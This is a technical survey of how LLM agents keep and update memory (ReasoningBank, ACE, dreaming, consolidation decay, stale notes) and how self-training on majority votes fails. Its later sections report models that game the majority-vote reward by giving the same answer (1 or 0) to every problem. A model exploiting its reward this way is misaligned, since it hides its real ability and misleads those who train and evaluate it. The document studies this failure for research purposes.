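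*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) stores strategies drawn from an agent's failures as well as its successes. After each task, a judge model labels the episode a success or a failure without seeing a reference answer. The agent then extracts strategies that worked if the episode was a success, or pitfalls to avoid if it was a failure. It writes each one as an item with a title, a one-sentence description and a longer explanation. The harness appends the new items to the store. Before the next task, it uses embeddings to find relevant past episodes and inserts their items into the prompt.

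The researchers compared these designs on WebArena, a set of tasks on working copies of websites such as a shop and a forum. Synapse, one of the alternatives, stores whole transcripts of earlier successes. The figures are percentages of tasks completed:

| Model | No memory | Synapse | Agent Workflow Memory | ReasoningBank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.5 | 42.1 | 44.1 | 48.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.7 | 47.7 | 47.6 | 53.9 |
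| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.7 | 42.6 | 40.8 | 46.3 |

A routine from one site can mislead an agent on another. Agent Workflow Memory reduced Gemini 2.5 Flash's success rate from 10.3% to 3.4% on tasks that span several sites, although that is a difference of only two tasks.

Most of ReasoningBank's gain comes from lessons drawn from successes. On the shopping tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 39.0% without memory, 46.5% with lessons from successes only and 49.7% with lessons from both successes and failures. Failures are useful only if the extraction step treats them as failures. Adding them to Agent Workflow Memory lowered its score from 44.4% to 42.2%, presumably because a template taken from a failed episode leads the agent to fail again.

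The lessons depend on the judge's labels, which were right only 72.7% of the time. When Ouyang and colleagues simulated judges with accuracies between 70% and 90%, the success rate hardly changed, though perfect labels gave the best result. The arithmetic of faulty evaluators would suggest a larger effect, possibly because it doesn't account for the lessons being only hints. The agent can ignore a bad hint if it conflicts with the page it is viewing, whereas a bad change to its code takes effect regardless.

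### Small edits instead of rewrites

ReasoningBank merges by appending, which keeps everything but lets the store grow indefinitely. The opposite approach is to have a model rewrite the whole memory after every task. Dynamic Cheatsheet, a method that keeps a running document of strategies and code, can work this way. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested it on AppWorld, where agents write code to operate simulated applications such as email. After 60 steps, the memory held 18,282 tokens and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step, the model rewrote the memory into 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent scored without any memory.

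One rewrite deleted more than 99% of the agent's notes and left it performing worse than if it had never taken any. Zhang and colleagues call this context collapse and regard it as a general risk of asking a model to rewrite a long text in full. They describe only one case, which isn't enough to estimate how often collapse occurs.

Their alternative, ACE, treats the memory as a list of separate entries. Each entry has an identifier and two counters, which record how often the agent found it helpful or harmful. A generator attempts the task and marks the entries that helped or misled it. A reflector then extracts lessons from the attempt, and a curator turns them into a few new or changed entries. Ordinary code, rather than a language model, merges these into the list. Adding unrelated notes would therefore not change the wording of the leap-day note.

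ACE still has to remove duplicates, which it does by comparing embeddings. This may work poorly for notes like the coding agent's. "Yearly renewals on 29 February move to 1 March" and "monthly payments due on 29 February move to 28 February" are similar sentences with different instructions, and ACE could remove one of them if the similarity threshold is too loose.

With DeepSeek-V3.1 as the model, ACE raised the average AppWorld score from 42.4 to 59.4 when it learned from training tasks with correct answers, and to 57.2 when it had only the results of running its code. Zhang and colleagues also tested a version that learned during the test. It scored 59.5, against 51.9 for Dynamic Cheatsheet, but it started with entries from the training tasks. Without those entries, ACE scored 56.1, so the fairer margin is about 4 points. Small edits also take less time. On a task of labelling terms in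 financial documents, ACE took about an hour and a half, compared with 18 hours for Dynamic Cheatsheet.

On the same financial task, the model scored 70.7% without memory. With ACE, it scored 76.7% when it received the correct answer after each question, but 67.3% when it did not. Preserving every entry is a disadvantage when poor feedback makes many of them wrong.

ACE's division of labour is only one possible design. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) lets an agent evolve the procedure for building its context, rather than fixing that procedure in advance.

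### Reorganising memory between tasks

An agent usually writes a note before it knows what later tasks will require. Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) describes dreaming, in which a model rereads its notes and transcripts between sessions, corrects errors and reorganises what it has stored. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic is letting Claude agents 'dream'* (2026) reported that Anthropic had added the feature to its hosted agents in May. According to kenhuangus, a dream takes an existing memory and up to 100 past sessions and writes a separate new memory, leaving the old one unchanged. A developer can therefore compare the two before switching.

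박정환's *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)* (2026), a Korean summary, describes the four layers of memory in Anthropic's scheme: transcripts, notes, a wiki and, at the top, a short text that the harness inserts at the start of every session. In the billing example, the transcript would hold the failed invoicing test, and a note would hold the rule about 1 March. The wiki, a set of linked pages on different topics, might have a page about dates that connects this note with the one on monthly payments. The top layer might include a line pointing to that page. Dreaming moves information between these layers.

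Anthropic tested how well different models write notes, using a benchmark in which an agent answers a series of questions about a database. After each question, the agent learns the correct answer and can write to a memory folder. Only this folder carries over to the next question. Memory raised Claude Opus 5.5's average score from 0.655 to 0.838 and Claude Sonnet 5.5's from 0.644 to 0.833.

An older model, Sonnet 4.6, left scattered files of unchecked guesses. 机器之心's *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好？* (2026), a Chinese account of the experiments, adds that more than half the time, the model answered without first reading its memory. An instruction to read the files first and test its guesses nearly doubled its score. But when Anthropic told Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 to record only failures, both lost most of the benefit of memory. This fits the ReasoningBank result, where recording failures helped when successes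 were recorded too.

In another experiment, models played the video game *Pokémon Red* with a folder for notes. After about 10,000 steps, Claude Sonnet 3.7 had written 413 files and earned one of the badges that mark progress. Many of its notes described things that soon changed, and it spent more and more of its time managing its notes. At one point it created six files and deleted nine over 17 steps without making a move in the game. Claude Fable 5 had about ten files and four badges. It kept plans, routes and rules, and left out anything the screen already showed, such as its location. Its notes came to 43,400 characters, compared with 978,000 for Sonnet 3.7, according to InternetUA's *Аналіз минулого досвіду. Anthropic навчила Claude бачити сни та виправляти власні помилки* (2026).

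Fable 5 is a much stronger model, so we can't tell from the comparison how much of its progress was due to better notes. Not all its rules were well founded, either. After seven failed attempts to catch a creature, it changed the timing of its button presses, succeeded at once and recorded the new timing as a technique. Catching creatures in the game depends partly on luck, so the timing may have made no difference.

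These results seem to conflict with Zhang and colleagues' argument that models benefit from long, detailed memories. The results probably differ because the notes contain different kinds of information. Instructions for using an email application stay true from task to task, while a record of the player's position is out of date after one step.

A false note caused more trouble than a useless one. The player has to cross a mountain from west to east, and a one-way drop near the entrance leads back to the road before the mountain. Claude wrongly noted that a building west of the mountain was on the east side. When it left the building, it concluded that it had already crossed and recorded the mountain as done. It then fell down the drop and attributed the fall to walking too far west. With the false note in memory, it fell three times and never reached the next city. Anthropic ran a dream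 on the same folder. The dream compared the notes with the session records and corrected the error, and Claude then crossed the mountain. This was one pair of runs on an error that the researchers had already found, so it shows that dreaming can repair such a note, but not how often it would.

Dreaming can also build a memory from documents. Over 128 sessions, Claude Opus 5 agents wrote a wiki about some 350,000 internal files from a software company. 机器之心 reports scores on 25 questions, measured as the share of grading criteria met. With the wiki alone, the score rose from 13% after two sessions to 48% after 128, but ordinary search of the files scored 53%. Search and the finished wiki together scored 61% and used about 20,000 fewer tokens per question, not counting the tokens used to build the wiki.

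The wiki's benefit depended on the questions. On 24 questions about company mergers, more than half of which required several documents, Claude scored 87% with a wiki and 73% with search alone. When most answers could each be found in a single document, the wiki gave no clear advantage. In one case, the agents wrote a wiki that was larger than its source documents (203 KB compared with 115 KB).

Merging also caused losses in a simulated acquisition, where several agents wrote contract terms into one shared table and overwrote each other's entries. The resulting legal brief covered 41 of 57 required facts. After reviewing the failure, Claude rewrote the instructions so that a single agent wrote a separate page for each contract and quoted its terms word for word. The next brief covered more of the facts.

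The lines a dream promotes to the top layer need the most care, because an error there reaches every session. Space is also limited. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, loads only the first 200 lines or 25 KB of its automatic memory file, and according to its documentation, models follow long instruction files less reliably.

Outdated notes are a harder problem than false ones because nothing in the original record contradicts them. *The State of Agent Memory* (Bronsdon, 2026) cites a study in which the facts changed after the agent had stored them. An agent that only added to its memory scored 0.21, while one with no memory scored 0.31. The leap-day note could go out of date in the same way. If the company starts writing contracts that specify 28 February, the note will still match the old transcript, so a dream that compares the two will keep the note until a later episode records the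 change.

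## What happens to a memory after many updates

An agent in regular use updates its memory hundreds of times. Many memory designs have it reword its existing notes each time, so each version is based on earlier rewrites as well as on what happened. Researchers use the term consolidation for this process, which turns the records of many episodes into shorter, more general lessons. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied consolidation over long runs and found that memory usually helped at first, then lost much of its value, and sometimes ended up worse than no memory at all.

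### Early gains and later losses

The researchers tested two ways of giving the same episodes to the model that writes the memory. In the one-pass condition, the model read all the episodes together and wrote its lessons once. In the streaming condition, it received them one at a time or in small batches and updated the memory after each batch, as a working agent would have to. On the household game ALFWorld, streaming scored 17 to 38 points lower than one pass, and since the episodes were the same, the loss came from the updating.

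More experience could also make an agent perform worse. In the simulated shop WebShop, GPT-5.4-mini succeeded in 64% of 50 test episodes with an Agent Workflow Memory built from 8 examples. With a memory built from 128 examples, it succeeded in 20%, the same as without memory. In ScienceWorld, a text game of simple experiments, scores peaked near the 20th update and then fell through the 100th.

Poor episodes might explain such results, so the researchers ran a test in which every episode was useful. They used ARC-AGI puzzles, where the solver has to infer a rule from pairs of coloured grids, and chose 19 that GPT-5.4 had solved without memory. The model then built a memory from these puzzles with the correct solutions in front of it, and tried the same puzzles again. After ten rounds of streaming it solved 10 of the 19. With a memory built from the whole set at once, it solved 18. (The paper's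 abstract gives 54% as the share that failed, but the main text gives it as the share still solved, which is close to the 52.6% in the figure.)

Those numbers come from one run and overstate the difference. Over ten repeats, the streamed memory averaged 55.8% and the memory built in one batch averaged 70.0%, so even the better method made the model worse at puzzles it had been able to solve.

Zhang and colleagues also widened the set to 33 puzzles that GPT-5.4 solved at least half the time without memory. Its average solve rate was 58.5% without memory, 55.1% after one pass through the stream and 38.5% after ten. After ten passes, it failed to solve 13 of the 33 puzzles in any of ten runs. The no-memory figure is probably a little high because the researchers used those same runs to choose the puzzles, but this doesn't explain the fall from 55.1% to 38.5%.

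Stronger models and more freedom did not remove the decline. Four newer models worked through a stream of puzzles inside a general coding agent and could inspect, revise or delete their notes as they liked. These are their scores on 50 test puzzles, in percent:

| Model | No memory | Best score | Update at which it peaked | After 400 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78 | 80 | 32 | 68 |
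| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40 | 58 | 64 | 48 |
| GLM 5.2 | 22 | 44 | 64 | 22 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28 | 40 | 128 | 18 |

Claude Sonnet 5 still finished above its score without memory. Some of the decline is an artefact of measuring from the best score to the last, because the last score can fall below the best by chance but can never exceed it, and a single puzzle is worth two points. The same caution applies to the finding that seven published memory systems each fell from their peak in at least one setting. But two of the four models fell by 11 puzzles out of 50, which would rarely happen by chance.

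Padding the prompt with unrelated puzzles to about 790,000 tokens lowered accuracy by at most 3.6 points, so prompt length is not the explanation either.

### How the lessons go wrong

Zhang and colleagues trace the damage to three faults in how the model generalises.

The model groups the wrong episodes together. The puzzles came from six known families, so the researchers could check which ones the model combined. When it was allowed to keep raw examples, it eventually stored some from every family, but only after 71 updates and 568 examples. When it had to write lessons from eight new examples at every update, it often merged families that needed different solutions. The coding agent would make this mistake if it treated yearly renewals and monthly payments as one problem about missing dates.

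The model also drops the conditions under which a lesson applies. In ALFWorld, lessons about moving an object interfered with the similar task of cleaning an object and then moving it. In ScienceWorld, the researchers compared a single memory carried through 15 tasks with a fresh memory for each task, and a judge model labelled the entries. Overgeneral entries built up about five times as fast in the single memory, and useless entries about twenty times as fast. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (Lam, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of gradual distortion through repeated summarising "semantic drift".

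A narrow stream of tasks causes the opposite fault. After repeated updates on puzzles from one family, the model still solved exact copies of them but failed on simple variations, because its lessons described the examples rather than the method.

A single bad entry in memory can lower an agent's success rate. One WebShop memory contained a routine that led the agent to keep clicking to the next page of results when it should have bought the product. Deleting that routine raised the success rate.

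To find out which part of the update does the damage, the researchers restricted what GPT-5.4 could do as it processed the puzzles one at a time:

| What the model may do at each update | Accuracy after 400 updates |
|---|---|
| Add, delete and reword entries | 43.2 |
| Add entries only | 50.0 |
| Add and delete entries, but not reword them | 64.0 |
| Add entries only, without seeing the earlier ones | 70.0 |
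| Keep raw episodes and write no lessons | 76.6 |

The model scored 38.6 without any memory. Letting it reword entries lowered its score from 64.0 to 43.2. Letting it see earlier entries lowered its score from 70.0 to 50.0, presumably because it carried their mistakes into new ones. Even when it wrote lessons without doing either, the model scored 6.6 points lower with them than with the raw episodes, so some information is lost the first time it summarises.

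Hiding the old entries is impractical because the model can't avoid repeating itself. With eight puzzles per update, it wrote nearly five times as many entries and eventually overran its context window. Updating less often is more practical. With 32 puzzles per update and rewording allowed, accuracy after 400 puzzles was 59.0, compared with 43.2 for one puzzle per update.

### Raw episodes or lessons

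The last row of the table shows the simplest memory possible, with past puzzles and their solutions pasted into the prompt. A similar approach did well in ALFWorld, where Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5.4-mini records of single episodes, shortened but never merged. With these records, the model completed 91.1% of tasks, compared with 75.3% with ACE, 69.1% with Agent Workflow Memory and 51.6% without memory. Lessons sometimes worked better than records, as on the simulated applications of AppWorld, where Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 74% with ACE and at most 70% with raw records.

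Raw episodes probably work well because an agent reading a full record already knows its current task, while whoever writes a lesson has to guess which details will matter later. The failed invoicing test seems irrelevant until someone changes the invoicing module. Agents that could choose also kept mostly raw episodes, and those that could not write lessons did as well as those that could. In *Use and Disuse* (2026), an agent averaged 8.12 actions per ALFWorld task when it used stored facts and specific lessons directly, and 9.00 when it used a general playbook in the style of ACE. It completed nearly all tasks either way.

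These results seem to conflict with the ReasoningBank experiments, where whole transcripts helped less than written strategies. Those experiments used web tasks, whose transcripts are long and full of page content, and the transcript method kept only successes. Episodes in household games are short and similar to one another, which probably favours raw transcripts.

Raw records also can't accumulate forever. In *Semantic Density Does Not Predict Agent-Memory Collapse*, Gupta, Choudhary and Upadhyay (2026) ran GPT-5.4-mini through 5,000 crafting tasks and put its entire growing memory into each prompt. Between tasks 2,000 and 2,250, the prompt passed the model's limit of 272,000 tokens, and every later test scored zero. That memory held written lessons, and full transcripts would have filled the space sooner. Searching a large store for a few relevant episodes avoids the limit, but the search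 has to find the right ones, and the agent still has to work out what they have in common every time. Zhang and colleagues accept that agents will eventually need general lessons, but argue for writing them less often and keeping the evidence.

An agent can also get worse after many updates if it never merges its lessons. *Hippo* (Song, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent that added lessons from its successes and failures and never consolidated them. Its performance rose, then fell below that of an agent without memory. A wrong lesson in such a memory stays uncorrected, and the agent keeps retrieving it.

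### Luck and the order of tasks

Most published gains from memory were measured in a single run through a benchmark in its standard order. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, repeated such tests three times and then shuffled the tasks. They tested Agent Workflow Memory and ReasoningBank with GPT-5-mini on three sets of web tasks. They told the model that writes the memory whether each attempt had succeeded, so mistakes in judging success could not explain the results.

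In 17 of 24 comparisons, scores varied more between runs when the agent had memory than when it didn't. They varied less in 5 and equally in 2. On tasks involving the code-hosting site GitLab, the gap between the best and worst run was 4.4 points without memory and 7.8 with ReasoningBank. Three runs give only a rough estimate of spread, but a gap that size is larger than many published improvements.

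The extra variation arises because each run writes its own memory. In one set of tasks, the agent had to look up distances on a map website that sometimes failed to load. When it failed, the agent used the haversine formula, which gives the distance between two points along the surface of a sphere and ignores roads. The estimate was occasionally close enough to count as correct, so the agent recorded the formula as a good strategy. The earlier this happened in a run, the more often the agent retrieved the formula and used it on later tasks, even when the website could have given the route. A slow website can therefore affect dozens of tasks, whereas an agent without memory would have lost only one.

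Task order had a larger effect. In the standard order on WebArena, ReasoningBank raised the average success rate by 1.5 points, from 54.8% to 56.3%, which could easily be chance (*p* = 0.23). In shuffled order, it lowered the rate by an average of 4.5 points. The standard order puts easier tasks first. In parts of the benchmark, the agent without memory solved about 75% of the early tasks and fewer than 40% of those after the first 150. An agent that starts with easy tasks can collect sound notes before it reaches hard ones. If it starts with hard tasks instead, it may fill its memory with guesses about why it failed. ReasoningBank was less sensitive to order on VisualWebArena, a related benchmark with images.

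The small gain in the standard order also suggests that these methods help strong agents less. In its original tests, ReasoningBank raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by about 7 points, but GPT-5-mini starts at roughly the score Gemini ended with. When Song and colleagues tried ReasoningBank with the much stronger GPT-5.6 Sol, the model's score rose only from 64.2% to 64.4%.

Ye and colleagues read the memories and found that many lessons were sensible but useless in that setting. The model writing them didn't know the agent could only operate a browser, so it recommended programming interfaces the agent couldn't reach. It also misread vague tasks. One user mentioned grinding their teeth and asked to be shown something that would help, meaning a mouth guard from the shop. The agent advised seeing a dentist, failed the task, and recorded a lesson about gathering patient details before giving medical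 guidance.

The researchers then gave the memory-writing model the grading criteria, error messages from failed clicks and a plain statement of what the agent could do. ReasoningBank's score rose from 49.8% to 52.7% in one shuffled order and by 1.1 points in the other. Both scores remained below the 54.8% that the agent achieved without memory. The fix also depended partly on grading criteria, which few real users supply.

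### Facts that change

Lessons can also go out of date. In *TEPA*, Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) had an agent choose tools for a series of tasks, then reversed which tool worked without telling the agent. After the reversal, their method, also called TEPA, succeeded 95.0% of the time, compared with 21% for an agent that kept every note. This is the study Bronsdon cites, in which outdated memory scored worse than no memory.

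A short calculation shows when old notes do more harm than good. Suppose the agent retrieves an outdated note with probability *ξ* and follows it with probability *η*. If it then always fails, the note costs *ξη* in success rate. If *b* is the benefit of the notes that are still valid, memory is worse than no memory whenever

*ξη* > *b*

If the coding agent retrieves the old renewal rule in 60% of relevant episodes and follows it in half of those, it follows the old rule in 30% of relevant episodes. The other notes then have to add more than 30 percentage points to make up for it. Better search doesn't help, because the old rule matches the question as well as the new one does.

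TEPA stores each note as a key and a value, such as "date for leap-day renewals" and "1 March". It counts how often later evidence supports the value (*s*) or contradicts it (*f*) and estimates the note's reliability as (*s* + 1)/(*s* + *f* + 2). When this drops below 0.3, the note moves to an archive that the agent doesn't search. This rule alone would be slow, because a note with 20 confirmations would need 49 contradictions before it was archived. TEPA therefore also removes a note when its recent record is poor, which can happen after as few as three observations. Without any removal, TEPA's success rate after the reversal fell to 21.1%.

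The 95% result shows that the bookkeeping works, but it is weak evidence of how language models would behave, because a simple program acted on the memory in that test. The method also needs facts with clear keys. On questions that required several linked facts, TEPA with a language model answered only 4% correctly. In a test with changing user preferences, it did no better overall than an agent with no memory, although it did not fall to 13.8% as the agent with every old note did.

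A note often goes out of date without anything contradicting it directly. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who cycles to work and later mentions a broken leg. The second statement doesn't mention cycling, but an assistant planning next week's commute should take it into account. On 400 such cases, the best model tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 55.2%. Many models could say that a fact was out of date when asked directly, but accepted it when a question assumed it was still true. The memory system LightMem often had the old note in view when the new information arrived, but marked only 3.3% of those notes for updating.

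Chao and colleagues got better results by having a model check related notes as soon as new information came in and mark each one as valid, outdated or uncertain. With GPT-4o-mini, this raised the score from 8.7% to 68.0%. Most of the gain came from recognising outdated facts when asked about them directly and from rejecting questions that assumed they were still true. When the user asked for help and the system had to apply the change unprompted, it succeeded in only 32% to 43% of cases. A related proposal, *PACMI* (2026), records which notes depend on which others, so that replacing one fact also flags the conclusions drawn from it.

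### Looking for warning signs

If memory declines after a peak, an agent could stop updating it in time, provided something gives warning. One popular idea is that repeated rewriting makes the notes more alike until the agent can't tell them apart. Gupta and colleagues tested this on 805 saved memories from 13 methods, most of whose usefulness Zhang's group had already measured. For a memory of *n* notes, they computed the average similarity of all pairs,

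*ρ* = 2/(*n*(*n* − 1)) × the sum over all pairs of cos(*eᵢ*, *eⱼ*)

where *eᵢ* is the embedding of note *i* and the cosine is 1 for embeddings that point the same way. They then looked for the moment when *ρ* changed and the moment when accuracy began to fall. The median lead was zero, so similarity gave no advance warning. None of 13 other statistics passed the test they had fixed beforehand.

The test could have missed a weak signal, because both moments were identifiable in only seven series for *ρ* and at most 18 for any statistic. Under a looser definition of decline, the distance from each note to its nearest neighbour shrank about 50 updates before the decline, but counting the notes gave just as much advance warning.

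Classifiers trained on the saved memories also failed to predict collapse on new data. They raised false alarms at 56.9% of decisions about memories that were still stable, and flagged only 18% of decisions made after performance had fallen to zero. Performance in those runs fell to zero because the prompt was overfull, which a token count would have predicted. Memories with a size limit showed no sudden collapse over 5,000 tasks, although a single run of each can't rule out a slow decline.

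Tracking results for each note may be more useful than measuring the whole memory. Simsek (2026), in *When to Forget*, proposes two counters per note, one for successful episodes in which the agent retrieved it and one for failures. The note's Memory Worth is the share of successes:

*MW* = successes / (successes + failures)

Simsek proves that a note's Memory Worth score settles at the true probability of success when the agent retrieves the note. The proof requires, among other things, that the agent keeps retrieving the note and that this probability stays constant. In a simulation of 10,000 episodes with randomly chosen notes, the ranking by Memory Worth closely matched the ranking by true usefulness (a rank correlation of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement). In a smaller test with real text, an outdated note's score fell from about 0.97 to 0.17.

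A note's score doesn't show whether the note caused the agent's success or failure. If the coding agent retrieves its leap-day note only for difficult bugs, the note will score poorly even if it is excellent advice. When Simsek simulated this problem, the correlation fell to −0.33, so deleting the lowest-ranked notes would have removed some of the best. Two notes that the agent always retrieves together also get the same score, even if only one is useful.

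### Keeping lessons tied to their evidence

Some newer designs try to improve the lessons themselves. Hippo, the method of Song and colleagues, attempts each task several times and compares the attempts, because a single success may be due more to luck than to the strategy. This takes more compute per update. Hippo records the decision that seemed to matter and when to use it, then compares this with related notes. If two notes conflict, it replaces them with versions that state when each applies, such as one rule for yearly renewals and another for monthly payments. With GPT-5.6 Sol, this raised the WebArena score from 64.2% to 72.9%, and the score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, from 81.5% to 88.5%. The ReasoningBank agent in the same comparison also learned from several attempts per task, so the extra attempts alone don't explain Hippo's lead.

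*Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes WikiTrace, a system that links each lesson to a short account of why the attempt succeeded or failed, and to the full transcript. The agent starts with the lessons and opens the transcript if a lesson lacks detail, conflicts with another or comes from a failure. In one ALFWorld case, an agent with a conventional memory had stored the rule that a task was complete once an object stood next to a lit lamp. The transcript behind the rule contradicted it, but the agent had no access to the transcript and failed a task it could solve without memory.

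Across eight sets of tasks, the average score was 79.5 without memory, 87.0 with the lessons alone and 90.2 with the links added. On tasks the agent usually solved without memory, it failed 6.5% of the time with the lessons alone and 4.5% with the links. When run again without memory, it failed 9.7% of the time on those same tasks, so a failure after a memory update is not necessarily caused by the memory. Lee and colleagues built each memory from a fixed set of episodes and never updated it. The links should make a bad lesson easier to catch in a memory that keeps changing, but nobody has measured whether they prevent the decline over hundreds of updates.

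## Training the model on its own experience

A developer can also train the model on the agent's own work. This stores lessons in the model's weights, so they no longer depend on a note reaching the prompt. The model first generates attempts at a set of tasks. An evaluator scores the attempts, a filter selects which ones to train on, and training changes the weights to make the selected attempts more probable. The updated model then generates the next batch.

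For the billing program, the model might attempt each of a thousand old bug reports sixteen times while the harness runs the tests on every repair. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer keeps the transcripts that passed and trains the model to reproduce them. In reinforcement learning, training typically raises the probability of attempts that scored above the average for their task and lowers the probability of those that scored below it, so the model learns nothing from a task on which all sixteen attempts get the same score.

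Any improvement has to come from the scores. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, point out that a model that learned to reproduce its predecessor's output perfectly would be the same as its predecessor.

### Rewards from outside and from the model itself

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) divides rewards that need no human answer key into two kinds. External rewards come from checks such as running a program or verifying a proof. Intrinsic rewards come from the model's own confidence or from the agreement among its answers. Because an intrinsic reward depends on the model's weights, training changes the standard used to score the model, whereas a proof checker applies the same rules however good the model becomes.

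When He and colleagues trained a small model on about 17,000 mathematics problems using five different intrinsic rewards, the way training failed depended on the reward. Rewarding the total probability of an answer made the answers very short, because each extra token multiplies the total by a probability below one. Rewarding low average uncertainty produced repetitive text, because a repeated phrase is easy to predict. Training that rewarded agreement with the majority was one of the two slowest to degrade, but even with the most stable settings the researchers found, performance collapsed after about 1,000 training steps.

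They compared this with a number puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. The model checked its own solutions, which is much easier than finding them. Its checks became less accurate around step 200, then recovered, and it kept getting better at the puzzle. A version already trained to follow instructions improved from just above 60% to over 80% on the puzzle. He and colleagues count this as an external reward because arithmetic determines whether a solution is right, although the model still did the checking.

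### Training on the majority vote

*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* gives the standard algorithm for rewarding agreement:

1. Draw a batch of problems, usually 16.
2. Have the current model write 32 solutions to each.
3. Treat the most common final answer to each problem as correct.
4. Give a reward of 1 to every solution with that answer and 0 to the others.
5. Update the weights once and return to line 1.

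The method relies on the majority answer being correct more often than a single attempt (a positive generation-verification gap), which was true of the model at first. On two of three training sets, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model trained this way did about as well on new problems as one trained with the true answers, and its accuracy roughly doubled at its peak.

On the third and hardest set, DAPO, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then fell, while the reward jumped towards its maximum. By step 1,200, the model was giving the answer 1 to every problem, in the middle of incoherent text. Giving the same answer every time earns the maximum reward, because the algorithm rewards the model for agreeing with itself.

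Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, warned that a model could exploit majority voting by answering 0 to every mathematics problem. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, saw almost exactly this in Qwen2.5-3B, which they trained on science questions. At step 846, one question asked how to prepare a sugar solution. The model correctly calculated that the solution needed 68.4 grams of sugar, but gave 0 as its final answer. Another question asked for the maximum speed of a wheel, and the model derived the right formula but again answered 0. Both solutions earned the full reward. The model could still do the science, so its score understated its ability, whereas the model that answered 1 no longer produced any reasoning.

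### One problem in isolation

A calculation for a single problem shows how voting can make a model worse. Suppose the model gives the right answer 45% of the time and one particular wrong answer the other 55%. With enough samples, the wrong answer wins the vote. He and colleagues show that if training ran to completion against a fixed vote, the majority's share *p* would become

*p*′ = *p*·e^(1/*β*) / (*p*·e^(1/*β*) + 1 − *p*)

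where *β* sets the penalty for moving away from the previous model. In other words, each round multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/*β*) and those of the right answer by e^(−1/*β*). With 1/*β* = 0.5, the odds of the right answer start at 0.45/0.55 = 0.82 and fall to 0.50, 0.30 and 0.18. Its share goes from 45% to 33%, 23% and 15%. If it had started at 55%, the same three rounds would have raised it to 85%.

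A real training step moves the model in the same direction, but only part of the way. When the vote uses few samples, a minority answer can also win an early round by chance. *The Race Is Decided Early!* (2026) treats training on a fixed set of answers as a race between the leading candidates, and gives a way to predict before training which questions are still undecided.

He and colleagues trained a model separately on each of 25 problems, using a reward based on confidence instead of a vote. In only three cases, training changed whether the model's most probable answer was right. In the other 22, the model became more certain of the answer that was most probable at the start.

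### Why every problem gets the same answer

The slide towards a single answer cannot be explained by each problem settling on its own initial majority, because accuracy would then level off and different problems would still have different answers. One clue is that the slide depends on the amount of data. He and colleagues trained for 600 steps in every run, and found that training was stable on 32 or 128 problems but went wrong on 512 or more.

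Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, explains this with a model in which *N* problems have the same two possible answers. Let *zᵢ* be the log-odds that the language model gives the first answer to problem *i*, so a negative value means it prefers the second. Part of *zᵢ* is specific to the problem, and part comes from a shared parameter *v*, such as a general preference for one answer:

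*zᵢ* = *uᵢ* + *λv*

Under majority voting, *zᵢ* changes on average at the rate

(*η*/*N*)·*F*(*zᵢ*) + *η*·*λ*²·(average of *F* over all problems)

where *η* is the step size and *F* is the push that voting gives a problem towards its current favourite. The first term shrinks as *N* grows, because each problem gets a smaller share of the training. The second does not, because every problem contributes to *v*.

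If half the problems favour each answer, the shared pushes cancel. But sampling noise tips the balance slightly, and problems that are still undecided amplify the tilt. With three votes per problem, this happens while the probability of the first answer is between 21% and 79%. Problems outside that range resist the tilt. The outcome therefore depends on whether the problems become confident in their own answers before the shared preference pulls them over. More problems mean slower progress on each one, which gives the shared preference longer to grow. Collapse begins at about

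*N* = ln(1/*δ*) / (*λ*²·ln[*F**/*F*(*a*)])

where *δ* is the size of the initial tilt, *a* is the initial confidence and *F** is the largest value of *F*. In Ding's simulations, the numerator came to about 2.6. If the model starts by giving each favoured answer 62% of the time and *λ* = 0.1, collapse begins at about 500 problems. Doubling *λ* reduces this to about 126. (The choice of *λ* is arbitrary, so the resemblance to He and colleagues' threshold means nothing.)

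In a small neural network, removing the shared direction prevented the collapse and restoring it brought the collapse back, which is good evidence for the mechanism. However, the theory's predictions from the network's initial state were right no more often than predicting collapse every time. A bonus for varied answers failed to protect accuracy because the instability moved to another shared direction. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) attributes the collapse to the same combination of voting and shared parameters. Its remedy is to apply training updates directly to the reasoning before the final answer, but not to the text of the answer itself.

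### When wrong votes cancel out

Shared parameters can also help. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) argue in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* that the calculation for one problem is misleading, because a training step adds up the gradients of a whole batch. A gradient is the direction in which a problem's rewards would move the weights. At practical batch sizes, a problem's own gradient accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem, and the rest came from the other problems in the batch.

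A wrong vote therefore matters mainly if it pushes in the same direction as other wrong votes. If all the gradients are about the same size, the ratio *R* of misdirected movement to correct movement satisfies

*R*² = *ε*·(1 + (*εB* − 1)·*ρₑ*) / (1 + (*B* − 1)·*ρ*)

where *B* is the batch size, *ε* is the share of wrong votes, and *ρ* and *ρₑ* measure how far the correct gradients and the errors align with one another. Suppose 30% of the votes are wrong and *ρ* = 0.02, which is close to what the researchers measured. If the errors are unrelated (*ρₑ* = 0), *R* is 0.22 for a batch of 256 and 0.08 for a batch ten times larger. If the errors align as much as the correct gradients do, *R* is 0.35 and never falls below 0.30, however large the batch.

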